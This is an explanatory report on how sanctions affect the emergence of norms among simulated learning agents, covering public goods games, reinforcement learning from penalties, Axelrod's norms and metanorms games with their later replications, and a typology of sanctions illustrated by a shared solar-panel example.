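# How sanctions shape the norms that emerge among learning agents

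## What are norms and sanctions, and when has a norm emerged?

A social norm is a standard of conduct, such as queuing or returning a favour, that the members of a group expect of one another and uphold by reacting when someone keeps or breaks it. Norms need not be written down, and they often emerge without anyone deciding on them, as many people deal with one another and adjust to the results. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied this process in computer simulations, where simple programs called agents stand in for people. An agent chooses among actions, and a learning agent changes its choices based on the results of earlier ones. In the newest work, a large language model makes the choices.

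Social scientists call the reactions that uphold a norm sanctions. A fine, for example, takes money from the offender and can also show the offender and anyone watching that the group disapproves. Much of the research on norms among learning agents bears on whether the loss, the disapproval, or both change behaviour. This matters to designers because expressing disapproval usually costs less than imposing fines.

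### Norms, conventions and laws

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of a norm. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose 1986 simulations started much of this work, defined norms by behaviour. In his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting differently. *Engineering the emergence of norms* (Haynes, Luck and colleagues, 2017) notes that this makes a norm a matter of degree, so one can watch it grow or decay. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by beliefs instead. In her account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people prefer to follow a norm if they both expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to follow it too, and perhaps are ready to sanction them if they don't.

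A convention is a stable pattern that people follow because others do, like laying the fork to the left of the plate or using a particular sign language. Someone who ignores a convention bears the natural consequences of being out of step, and nobody needs to add a punishment. *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning* (Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, 2010) treats conventions as one of two kinds of norm. "Conventional" norms solve coordination problems, where people only have to settle on one of several equally good solutions. "Essential" norms restrain self-interest where each person would gain by breaking the norm at the group's expense. The paper argues that essential norms need outside rewards or punishments to take hold. Conventions don't need them, though sanctions may speed up their emergence.

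Many authors blur the distinction between conventions and norms. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) acknowledges it but then uses the two words interchangeably. This is harmless in a model without sanctions, but it misleads readers who apply a result about driving on the right to a problem like overfishing. A convention can also become a norm if a society that values conformity begins to punish people for breaking it.

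Norms also differ in where they come from. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes a prescriptive approach, in which a designer or authority writes obligations, permissions and prohibitions into the system as formal rules, from an emergent one, in which agents arrive at norms by interacting, imitating and adapting. It describes emergence as free of central enforcement, yet lists positive and negative social feedback among the things agents learn from. So emergence in this sense excludes sanctions by a central authority but allows sanctions by other agents. A designer can also go beyond prescribing rules and make the forbidden action unavailable. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, discuss such "regimented" systems, in which no agent can violate the norm and so there is nothing to sanction.

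Haynes and colleagues list three weaknesses of bottom-up norms, drawn from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: people disagree about what the norm requires, nobody can change it deliberately, and enforcement is haphazard. Such norms can still be stronger than law. Many army officers fought illegal duels because their peers regarded duelling as an obligation. Norms also don't have to be good for the people who live under them. Morris-Martin and colleagues give the example of extortion in places that the Mafia controls.

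### What counts as a sanction

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines a sanction as a reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, whose main aim is to promote compliance. In the paper's example, three neighbours pool the output of their solar panels to get a better price. Mary fails to maintain her panel, it breaks down, and the price drops. John and Joseph may demand compensation, suggest that she have the panel serviced, trust her less, or tell other people that she is unreliable, and Mary may blame herself. All of these are sanctions in this wide sense, and so are the thanks Joseph got for proposing the pool.

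"Sanction" is often used more narrowly, especially in computing, where it tends to mean a penalty for disobedience and sometimes also a reward for obedience. *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) uses "punishment" only for a loss imposed without a message, and "sanction" for a loss imposed with a deliberate message that the act broke a norm. Its finding that sanctions work better than punishment is therefore about the effect of adding the message. From here on, "sanction" has the wide sense of Nardin and colleagues, and "penalty" means a negative sanction that imposes a material loss.

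Even the wide sense of "sanction" excludes some consequences of breaking a norm. In their 2010 overview, Villatoro and colleagues count the benefit of not crashing as a positive sanction on drivers who keep to the agreed side. They also cite a classification by Posner and Rasmusen that includes "automatic" sanctions, which befall anyone who fails to coordinate. On the definition used here, a crash is not a sanction, because nobody causes it to make drivers comply.

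One can object that a definition of norms should not mention sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites anthropological evidence of norms without sanctions, and people who keep complying when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. Counting guilt as a sanction answers part of this objection, but perhaps not all of it. In the simulations in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents also settle on a shared set of norms without enforcement, by inferring from one another's conduct which norms hold and trying to comply with the likely ones. The result depends on agents being motivated enough to comply with whatever norms they find. This is a strong assumption, because agents that care only about their own payoff need sanctions to motivate them.

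### The public goods game

Economists study the problem that essential norms solve with an experiment called the public goods game. Take four players with 20 tokens each. Every player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put in nothing. So a player who contributes c, when the four together contribute C, ends with

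20 − c + 0.4 × C.

If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pot holds 60 and returns 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24, while the fourth player, the free-rider, ends with 44 because he also kept his original 20.

Each token put into the pot yields 1.6 tokens for the group but only 0.4 for its owner, who loses 0.6. A player therefore gains 12 tokens by withholding all 20, whatever the others do. A player who contributes all 20 when no one else contributes ends with just 8. This is a social dilemma, because each player gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The two-person version is the prisoner's dilemma. According to Villatoro and colleagues (2010), a collective project has the same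 structure when a player's own contribution returns less to that player than it costs, as it does here, where 20 tokens return 8.

Some joint projects are more favourable to cooperation. In the "assurance" game they also describe, a player whose partner cooperates gets 5 for cooperating and only 3 for defecting, so cooperation holds once people expect it. It is hard to start, though, because nobody wants to cooperate alone, for example by being the only person who turns up to a demonstration.

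Suppose next that the players learn what everyone contributed, and that each can then spend tokens to punish another player, who loses 3 tokens for every 1 spent. Free-riding earned 12 extra tokens, so the others must remove more than 12 to leave the free-rider worse off than if he had contributed. If they spend 4 tokens in total, he loses exactly 12 and ends with 32, the same as if he had contributed. If they spend 5, he ends with 29. If the three contributors each spend the same whole number of tokens, each must spend at least 2.

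| Outcome | Each contributor ends with | The free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | – |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |
| Three contribute, nobody punishes | 24 | 44 |
| Three contribute, each spends 1 token on punishment | 23 | 35 |
| Three contribute, each spends 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Three contribute, each spends 3 | 21 | 17 |

When each contributor spends 2 on punishment, the free-rider earns 26, which is less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing but still more than any other player earns. A learner that compares the payoffs of its own actions would therefore stop free-riding, while one that copies the highest earner would start. The size of the penalty needed thus depends partly on how the agents learn.

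Punishing also costs the punisher. If one contributor pays for all five tokens alone, that contributor ends with 19, less than if nobody had contributed, while the other two contributors keep their 24. Leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free-riding.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Villatoro and colleagues used in their 2011 simulations, two cooperators get 3 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5. A penalty of 3 reduces the defector's payoff to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

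### How an agent learns from a penalty

The break-even sums assume players who know the rules and can calculate. Most simulated agents do neither. They learn by reinforcement, which means that they try actions, keep a running estimate of how much reward each one brings, and come to favour the actions with the higher estimates. Q-learning is a standard method of this kind. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. After acting, it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the stored number:

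Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The bracket holds the prediction error, the gap between what the agent got and what it expected. What it got includes the best value it now sees ahead of it, the maximum over the next actions a′, which the discount factor γ scales down because that value lies in the future. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, fixes how much of the error the agent corrects at once. When the agent faces the same one-off choice again and again, the future term drops out:

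Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ].

Such an agent might play the public goods game with three steady contributors. It has learned from experience to value contributing at 32 and free-riding at 44, and its learning rate is 0.1. It free-rides, but this time each of the others spends 2 tokens on punishing it, leaving it with 26. Its value for free-riding falls to 44 + 0.1 × (26 − 44) = 42.2.

The penalty has lowered the value of free-riding by 1.8, but free-riding still looks better than contributing. If the others punish free-riding every time, its value drops below 32, the value of contributing, only after the eleventh penalty. If they punish it only some of the time, its value settles around 44 minus 18 times the chance of punishment, so they must punish it more than two-thirds of the time to make contributing look better.

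The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions from its value estimates, and it must sometimes try the action that looks worse, or it would never find out that things had changed. An "ε-greedy" agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. COSMOS Summer School's *Tutorial 2* describes another common rule, softmax, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how strictly the agent follows its estimates. With β at 0.1, the single penalty above lowers the chance of free-riding from 77 to 73 per cent.

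The agent's update depends only on the size of the reward, so a penalty of 18 tokens changes the agent in the same way as losing 18 tokens by chance. It cannot learn from disapproval that does not reduce its reward. Any model in which messages affect agents has to add a mechanism for processing them.

### Conventions without sanctions

Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), asked whether a whole population of such learners would settle on one way of behaving through what they called social learning, in which each agent learns only from its own encounters, with a different partner each time. The usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. In a follow-up with agents on a grid, *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2007), two drivers who choose the same side get 4 each, and two who choose different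 sides get −1 each. Agents cannot observe other agents' encounters or tell their partners apart, so they cannot spread reputations or retaliate against a particular partner. The population still settled on one side, the left in about half the runs and the right in the other half. Adding one agent that always drove on the right did not speed this up, but adding four did.

How quickly a convention emerged depended heavily on the learning method. *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* (Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, 2008) describes a later version with 225 agents. Q-learners needed about 100 rounds, while agents using fictitious play, which choose the best reply to their opponents' past record, needed about 50,000.

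Both papers quote Axelrod's definition of a norm, which includes punishment, but study a game in which nobody punishes anyone. A driving convention can emerge without punishment because, once most drivers keep right, a driver who goes left loses 5 in a typical encounter, so each driver learns to keep right. In the public goods game, a player who stops contributing when contributing is the common practice gains 12, so the same learning rule would cause contributions to fall.

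### When has a norm emerged?

Researchers usually say that a norm has emerged once a share of the population, chosen in advance, behaves alike. Haynes and colleagues report that most definitions set this share at 90 per cent, a figure they trace to work by Kittock, Shoham and Tennenholtz, and Delgado between 1994 and 2002, while a few authors require 100. Morris-Martin and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent, and one model that counted a norm as emerged once it had more followers than any rival. They also argue that "emergence" should name the whole process, from a behaviour's first appearance, through its spread, to the point where it reaches the threshold, and this report uses the word in that sense.

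Different criteria for when a norm has emerged measure different things. The two driving papers use the average payoff and declare a norm at 3.5 out of a possible 4. With payoffs of 4 and −1, nine in ten encounters must go smoothly to reach that average. If 90 per cent of agents drove on the right and met at random, only 82 per cent of encounters would go smoothly, and the average would be 3.1, below the threshold. The Q-learners of 2008 made a random move one time in ten, so even if every one of them had learned the convention, the average would be only about 3.53, barely above the threshold.

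Researchers rarely state how long the agreement has to last. Morris-Martin and colleagues observe that in most simulations, researchers declare that a norm has emerged as soon as the count reaches the threshold, although the population might later revert. They also raise the more basic doubt that an observer may see a norm when the agents have only learned which action brings the highest reward and have no concept of a norm.

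Counting how many people behave a certain way can suggest a norm where none exists or miss one that does. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes brushing one's teeth in the morning as a habit that nearly everyone shares but that doesn't depend on what anyone expects of others. It also describes the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch. Hardly anyone could have been seen sharing, but the norm of sharing still affected how they hunted.

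For payoff-driven agents, a better test of whether a norm needs enforcement is to stop the sanctions and see whether the behavior continues. The driving convention would survive because no one was enforcing it, but contributions would not. The agent that needed eleven penalties before free-riding looked worse than contributing is left with an estimate of about 31.7 for free-riding. A single unpunished try, worth 44, raises that estimate to 32.9, back above the value of contributing. Even if the others had kept punishing the agent until its estimate fell to 26, four unpunished tries would be enough to bring it back above that value.

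## How can the threat of punishment establish a norm, and who punishes those who do not punish?

In the public goods game, free-riding returns soon after punishment stops, so contributions last only if some players keep paying to punish. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), Axelrod used simulations to test whether self-interested agents would do so. In the first, the norms game, agents can punish those who break a norm. In the second, the metanorms game, they can also punish those who saw a violation and did not punish it.

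### The norms game

Twenty agents take turns choosing whether to defect, which means doing something that benefits the agent and hurts everyone else, such as dropping litter in a park. Before each choice, the agent learns S, the chance that each of the others will see it if it defects. The program draws S at random between 0 and 1.

Two traits determine an agent's behavior. Its boldness, B, is the risk it will accept, so it defects whenever S is below B. Its vengefulness, V, is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. Both traits range from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh and start at random values for each agent.

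| Event | Effect on the agent who acts | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting | +3 | −1 for each of the 19 others |
| Punishing a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |

If every agent defects, each gains 3 and loses 19, so all of them end up 16 points worse off than if nobody had defected. Whether a single agent gains by defecting depends on how vengeful the others are. Each of the 19 sees the defection with probability S and then punishes it with probability V, so on average the defector gets

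3 − 9 × 19 × S × V = 3 − 171 × S × V.

When S is 0.1 and the others' average vengefulness is 0.5, about its level at the start of a run, an agent can expect to lose 5.55 points by defecting. With the same S, if vengefulness has dropped to 0.1, the agent can expect to gain 1.29 points.

Each agent keeps its traits for life, and selection changes the mix of traits between generations, so the agents don't do this calculation themselves. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) describe the procedure in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, a re-implementation of Axelrod's model. After every agent has had four chances to defect, the program compares their scores and builds a new generation. An agent that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leaves two copies of itself, an agent at least one standard deviation below it leaves none, and the rest leave one each. The program then adds or removes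 agents at random to return the population to 20. It stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping when an agent is copied, so new combinations keep appearing. In *The evolution of metanorms*, Prietula and Conway (2009) interpret this process as people copying behaviour that works for others, not as literal birth and death.

### Why vengefulness declines

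Axelrod ran the norms game five times, for 100 generations each. Only one run ended with a norm, meaning very low boldness and high vengefulness. Two ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, so agents defected freely and nobody punished them. In the other two, both traits were low.

Hardly anyone defects in that last outcome, so a count of behaviour would show a norm, but nothing protects it. If no agent is vengeful and a mutation makes one of them fully bold, that agent defects four times and scores 12, while each of the others loses 4. The bold agent then leaves two copies, and the others leave one each. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, describe a run in which both traits stayed low until about the 60th generation, when such a mutant appeared. Boldness then rose to 1 and remained there.

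Vengefulness falls because agents lose points when they punish. Early in a run, many agents punish, so bold agents score badly and disappear. If everyone else has a boldness of 4/7, an agent that punishes every defection it sees will punish about 12 per generation and lose about 25 points by doing so. An agent that never punishes avoids this loss and benefits just as much from having fewer bold agents around to hurt it. Selection favours this behaviour, which is called second-order free-riding. The loss from punishing shrinks as boldness falls, to about 1.6 points per generation when everyone else's boldness is 1/7, but punishers are still at a disadvantage, so vengefulness tends to keep falling until bold agents can return.

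Galan and Izquierdo point out an exception. A penalty takes 9 points from its target and only 2 from the punisher, so an agent that punishes a single rival gets ahead of that rival. The advantage disappears when there are many defectors, because the punisher loses points for every penalty it imposes, while each defector loses points only for its own. In a population where everyone always defects, a lone agent that always punished would see about 38 defections per generation and lose 76 points punishing them, while each defector would lose only about 18. This makes it very hard for punishment to return once a norm has collapsed.

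Axelrod ran the game only five times and got three different outcomes, so he had little evidence of where it was heading, but he judged that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed. They also analysed a simplified version mathematically and found that the only state a single mutant could not invade was the one with full boldness and no vengefulness.

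### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that agents should punish those who fail to punish violators. In the metanorms game, if an agent sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 remaining agents notices this, again with probability S, and then punishes the shirker with probability V. The shirker loses 9 points and the agent punishing it loses 2, as before.

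This changes the price of doing nothing. Punishing a defector costs the witness 2 points. Letting the defection pass now costs, on average,

9 × 18 × S × V = 162 × S × V.

When S is 0.1 and V is 0.5, that comes to 8.1 points, so an agent loses far fewer points by punishing. Selection therefore favours vengeful agents if enough of the others are already vengeful. All five of Axelrod's runs ended with a norm. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if a population starts with favourable enough traits.

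The obvious objection is that somebody now has to punish those who fail to punish the shirkers. Prietula and Conway cite several critics on this point, including Henrich and Boyd, who argue that metanorms move the free-rider problem up a level. In Axelrod's game, an agent loses 2 points when it punishes a shirker, but nobody would punish it for letting the shirker off. By the reasoning that applied to the norms game, agents should stop punishing shirkers.

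In Axelrod's model, a single number sets how readily each agent punishes both defectors and shirkers, the agents who fail to punish defectors. Punishing shirkers lowers an agent's payoff, but an agent that does less of it also spares more defectors, which exposes it to punishment. Axelrod thought the system could unravel without this link. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* supports him. It reports that evolution drives down the willingness to punish shirkers unless the modeller ties it to the willingness to punish defectors. Galan and Izquierdo also doubted that a norm could last without the link. But when Prietula and Conway gave agents two separate traits, a norm against defection still emerged, and the agents enforced it more efficiently than before. They used 100 runs per condition and more generations than Axelrod. The two findings may be compatible, since a norm in these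 games can look secure for a very long time before it collapses.

It is also unclear how often people punish those who do not punish. Prietula and Conway quote the sociologist James Coleman's example of the London financial district, where bankers refuse to deal with anyone who has broken the code of ethics or who deals with someone who has. Coleman thought this was hard to maintain outside a close community with similar interests. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom they also cite, found few documented cases. Galan and Izquierdo quote Yamagishi and Takahashi's point that someone who grumbles at a colleague for arriving late to a meeting would seldom grumble at the others for not complaining.

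Axelrod also tried the game with two groups of unequal power, where defecting hurts only members of the other group. Without metanorms, members of the stronger group left it to one another to punish the weaker group, and both groups became bold. With metanorms, the stronger group could restrain the weaker more easily than the reverse. Prietula and Conway broadly reproduced this, but they got a true norm against defection only when they separated the two kinds of vengefulness, and it was the strong group's norm against defection by others.

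### Longer runs and different settings

Axelrod stopped his metanorm runs after 100 generations. When Galan and Izquierdo ran the same game 1,000 times, the norm was in place at generation 100 in almost every run, but by a million generations it had collapsed in nearly 70 per cent of them. The initial traits, which Axelrod thought important, did not affect the long-run odds, because mutation can eventually move the population from any state to any other.

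The norm fails because it deters nearly all defection. Once boldness is very low, agents defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen, and a witness who does nothing is then very unlikely to be seen either. Even if every agent is fully vengeful, ignoring a defection with an S of 0.01 loses an agent 1.62 points on average, while punishing it loses 2, so vengeful agents do slightly worse than lenient ones. As vengefulness falls, ignoring more visible defections also loses fewer points than punishing them. And when nobody defects at all, every agent scores zero whatever its vengefulness, so vengefulness drifts at random and may be low when the next bold agent appears.

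Galan and Izquierdo then changed Axelrod's penalties, which were extreme. In one round an agent could gain at most 3 points by defecting, but could lose up to 171 for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When they cut both the penalty for shirking and the points lost by imposing it to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly and stayed that way. In the example above, with S at 0.1 and V at 0.5, an agent would then lose 0.81 points by shirking instead of 8.1, which is less than it would lose by punishing. They also tried three other rules for choosing which agents to copy, all of which favoured successful agents, as Axelrod's did. The results varied widely. Under one of the rules, which repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the higher scorer, collapse was almost certain.

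Surprisingly, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 helped the norm, which then held in almost all runs. This happened because selection works on relative scores. With a reward of 3, a defector gains 3 while each of the others loses 1, which puts it 4 points ahead of them. If everyone is fully vengeful, it then loses 171 × S on average while each punisher loses 2 × S, so punishment sets it back by 169 × S relative to the others. The most successful boldness is therefore 4/169, or about 0.024. With a reward of 10, it is 11/169, or about 0.065. Agents then defect in slightly more visible situations, so witnesses who do nothing get caught more often and vengefulness remains advantageous.

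The replication also depended on small details. When nobody defects, all agents tie, and Axelrod's rules are unclear about what happens next. Galan and Izquierdo copied every agent twice and deleted half the copies at random, which makes vengefulness fluctuate. Mahmoud and colleagues give an example in which average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation for this reason alone. When they copied each agent once instead, the share of runs that collapsed fell to 13 per cent. They also varied the mutation rate.

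| Version of the metanorms game | Generations | Runs that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | 100 | 0 of 5 |
| Galan and Izquierdo, two copies after a tie | 1,000,000 | nearly 70% of 1,000 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, one copy after a tie | 1,000,000 | 128 of 1,000 |
| The same, mutation rate 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 40% of 1,000 |
| The same, mutation rate 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

In smaller sets of ten runs, collapse was most common at a mutation rate of around 0.5 per cent, where it happened in 80 per cent of runs. Mahmoud and colleagues could not fully explain the pattern.

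Axelrod concluded that the option to punish does not usually sustain a norm if punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff, and this has held up well. His conclusion that metanorms can sustain a norm holds for the first hundred generations under his own settings. Over longer periods, metanorms may only delay the norm's collapse, and whether they do more depends on arbitrary choices in his model. A delay could still be valuable, because nobody knows how many years a generation in the model represents, and a real group may change greatly before the norm would collapse.

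Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this fragility helps explain why societies set up central enforcement. If few people defect and few want to punish, members can pay a small levy to hire someone to punish for them, as frontier towns hired gunfighters to keep the peace. The levy stays affordable only while there are few defectors.

### Agents that learn and see less

Mahmoud and colleagues replaced reproduction with learning, in stages, because nobody can delete the less successful members of a file-sharing network and duplicate the rest, and because members usually cannot look up one another's scores and strategies.

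When low-scoring agents copied the single best agent, a norm emerged within 100 rounds but had collapsed by the end of runs of a million rounds, because the top scorer was often an agent that had escaped punishment by luck. For example, an agent that didn't punish others and happened to go unnoticed would score best, and the others would then copy its leniency. When low-scoring agents instead copied a random agent with an above-average score, the norm survived in every run.

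That success depended on an unrealistic assumption in Axelrod's game, where an agent can punish a shirker without having seen the original defection. Mahmoud and colleagues next required the agent to have seen both the defection and the shirking. If the two sightings are independent, the average loss from shirking drops from 162 × S × V to 162 × S² × V. With S at 0.1 and V at 0.5, a shirker loses 0.81 points on average, well below the 2 points an agent loses by punishing. Under this requirement, the norm collapsed in every long simulation run, even though agents still copied from the whole above-average group.

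*Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod's Model* (Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues, 2011) had already proposed a method that needs no copying. Each agent keeps three separate scores: what it gained and lost by defecting, what it lost by punishing others, and what it lost when others punished it for not punishing. After each round, agents with a below-average total adjust their traits. Such an agent has a 1 per cent chance of picking new traits at random. Otherwise, it lowers its boldness by 1/7 if it lost points overall by defecting, and raises it by 1/7 if not. It also lowers its vengefulness by 1/7 if it lost more by punishing than by failing to punish, and raises it by 1/7 if not. For example, an agent with a boldness of 5/7 and a vengefulness of 3/7 might move to 4/7 on both.

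The norm took hold in all 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, even with the limit on observation. The paper attributes this to the small steps. A lenient mutant can no longer multiply and take over. At worst it lowers the vengefulness of a few others by a seventh, which leaves them vengeful enough to correct it. The rule for ties probably also makes the norm more secure. When a below-average agent has neither punished anyone nor been punished for shirking, both its scores are zero, and the published algorithm makes it more vengeful.

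These agents could still potentially observe everyone. In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) placed them in networks where they could see and punish only their neighbours. Norms took hold in lattices, where agents are linked to those nearest to them, and in small-world networks, which add some long-distance links. Norms failed in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many neighbours and most agents have few. A hub has far more defections to deal with than an agent at the edge, so the same rule affects the two very differently. Letting agents change their traits by more when they had lost more solved this problem and eliminated violations. In a related experiment with fixed penalties, however, average vengefulness settled at only 0.4 to 0.7. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues report this in *Efficient Norm Emergence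 through Experiential Dynamic Punishment*, where they raised it to between 0.7 and 0.9 by adapting each penalty to the offender's record.

### Small defections and cheap punishment

Axelrod also suggested that norms are best at preventing small defections that can be punished at little loss to the punisher. *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis, AAMAS 2008) tested this with 100 agents wandering around a simulated park. Half of them littered at the start. An agent gained 0.5 points by littering and lost 0.5 by keeping the park clean, and each act of littering took a hundredth of a point from every agent. Some of the non-litterers punished litterers they met. A litterer reformed after a number of punishments that depended on how stubborn it was. Every agent started with 100 points and switched strategy if its score fell below 50.

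When punishing lowered the punisher's score by 0.01 points, everyone eventually stopped littering if a quarter or half of the non-litterers were punishers. If only a tenth were, littering declined at first, but the punishers' scores fell to 50. They then began to litter to regain points, and eventually everyone littered.

The researchers then held the share of punishers at a quarter and raised the cost of punishing. The norm against littering still emerged at a cost of 0.1, but at 0.5 the outcome varied from run to run, and at 1 and 10 everyone ended up littering. In another version, a simulated newspaper reported how dirty the park was, and non-litterers who had not punished before could start when the litter passed a certain level. With only a tenth of the non-litterers as regular punishers and a cost of 0.1, this established a norm that otherwise failed to emerge.

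Savarimuthu and colleagues concluded that Axelrod was right, but they tested only half of his claim, because they varied the cost of punishing and never the size of the defection. Evidence from the metanorms game points against the other half, since Galan and Izquierdo found that a norm was easier to keep when agents had more to gain by breaking it. In the park simulation, if everyone litters, each agent earns 0.5 and loses 1, for a total of −0.5, which is also what it gets if nobody litters. The norm against littering therefore brings the group no gain in points, though the simulation is still informative about whether a few punishers can bear the cost of enforcing a norm.

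### What a subtraction leaves out

In Axelrod's games, punishment only takes 9 points off the offender's score. The offender doesn't learn from the loss and keeps the same boldness for life, so the population becomes less bold only because offenders leave fewer copies. Agents that see a punishment don't become more careful either, and as Prietula and Conway note, agents have no memory of one another and no reputations.

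The learning agents of Mahmoud and colleagues respond to penalties only because the designers separated each agent's losses into three scores. With a single total, an agent could not tell whether it had lost points for defecting, for failing to punish, or because others had defected. A person who suffers a loss would have to learn the reason some other way, for instance by being told. Language-model agents can give such explanations, and something like a metanorm arose from their group discussion in a simulation by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), reported in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*.

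The litterers in the park are a partial exception. Savarimuthu and colleagues don't mention them losing points, only each litterer reforming after some number of punishments. The model would run the same way if those punishments were disapproving remarks.

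## What makes real sanctions subtler than reward and punishment?

In the simulated park, litterers responded only to the number of punishments. Real reactions differ in more than number. A fine takes money from the offender, advice can show the offender what to do instead, and a warning to other people may never reach the offender.

Nardin and colleagues drew on computing, law, sociology and psychology to classify sanctions along six dimensions. They wanted participants in systems where people and software interact, such as power grids, to be able to choose a suitable sanction instead of applying a fixed one. Their typology supplies distinctions that experiments can test, but it doesn't predict which sanctions work.

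### The six dimensions

A sanction's purpose is its intended effect. Punishment and reward change what the target wants to do. Punishment here includes guilt and gossip as well as monetary penalties. The other three purposes affect what the target can do. Incapacitation makes violations impossible for a limited time, as when a regulator bars an energy broker from signing new contracts for 30 days. Guidance teaches the target how to comply. Enablement gives the target the opportunity or means to comply, for example by letting a broker with a good record trade around the clock instead of eight hours a day.

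Sanctions can be formal or informal, depending on the issuer. Formal sanctions rest on a recognised authority, while informal ones include ridicule and praise. Polarity is whether a sanction is positive or negative. Discernability is whether the target is almost certain to notice it. An unnoticeable sanction can be useful to someone who fears retaliation.

Locus and mode depend on who receives a sanction and whom it is about. Suppose agent A warns agent B that agent C is untrustworthy. A is both the source, who comes up with the sanction, and the sender, who delivers it. B is the receiver, and C is the target, whom the warning is about. If B repeated the warning to a fourth agent, B would also become a sender, but A would arguably remain the source.

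A sanction's locus is self-directed if the sender and receiver are the same agent, as when people blame themselves, and other-directed if they are different agents. Its mode is direct if the receiver is also the target, as with a fine, and indirect if the target is someone else. If A warns B about C, the sanction is indirect because it harms C only if B or others act on the warning.

Five purposes and five two-way distinctions allow 160 combinations. Nardin and colleagues classify 20 sanctions from an imaginary energy market, and these fall into only 12 combinations, none of which involves enablement. Some of the dimensions also overlap. In all 20 cases, the purpose determines the polarity. The direct sanctions are all noticeable, and the indirect ones are all unnoticeable except for two legal complaints, which go through a regulator but are hard for the target to miss. The typology may therefore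 need fewer than six dimensions in practice.

### Mary's solar panel

In one case from the energy market, a neighbour named Mary fails to maintain her solar panel. A broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to anyone who supplies at least 1,000 kWh in a month, and 2 cents to anyone who supplies less. Mary, John and Joseph can each produce about 400 kWh, so none of them can get the higher price alone. They agree to pool at least 350 kWh each while they are all on vacation, which would earn them $52.50, or $17.50 each. Then Mary's panel breaks down. If it produces nothing, John and Joseph sell 700 kWh at the lower price and get $7 each, so Mary's neglect has cost each of them $10.50.

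Nardin and colleagues classify five possible reactions:

| Reaction | Receiver | Purpose | Issuer | Locus | Mode | Polarity | Discernability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary blames herself | Mary | Punishment | Informal | Self-directed | Direct | Negative | Noticeable |
| The neighbours suggest regular servicing | Mary | Guidance | Informal | Other-directed | Direct | Positive | Noticeable |
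| They trust her less | John and Joseph | Punishment | Informal | Self-directed | Indirect | Negative | Unnoticeable |
| They ask for compensation | Mary | Punishment | Formal | Other-directed | Direct | Negative | Noticeable |
| They tell others she is unreliable | Other consumers | Punishment | Informal | Other-directed | Indirect | Negative | Unnoticeable |

Compensation counts as formal because it is a legal claim, even though John and Joseph are not authorities. Lost trust counts as self-directed because the two men change only their own minds. It still affects Mary indirectly when they later choose other partners.

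Many simulations would reduce all five reactions to a number subtracted from Mary's payoff. This works best for compensation. If she pays John and Joseph the $21 they lost, her payoff falls by 21. But she can't learn from the number alone what she did wrong. A simple reinforcement learner lowers its estimate for whatever action it took, and Mary both joined a pool and skipped the servicing, so she might learn to stay out of pools. The advice doesn't reduce her payoff, so it would enter the model as zero, even though it identifies the action she needs to change.

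Gossip would also enter as zero at first, because Mary loses nothing while her neighbours are talking. She loses money later if nobody will form a pool with her next year, because she will then sell her 350 kWh alone for $7 instead of $17.50. Nardin and colleagues note that a target can't easily connect an unnoticeable sanction with the act that caused it. A Q-learner in Mary's position would have the same trouble. Its situation would look the same before and after the gossip, so it might attribute the lost $10.50 to something it did more recently.

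A modeller can produce these effects with ordinary payoffs, but only by adding agents that remember past conduct, pass on messages and choose their partners. The modeller then no longer sets Mary's loss in advance, because it depends on what others learn about her and how they use that information.

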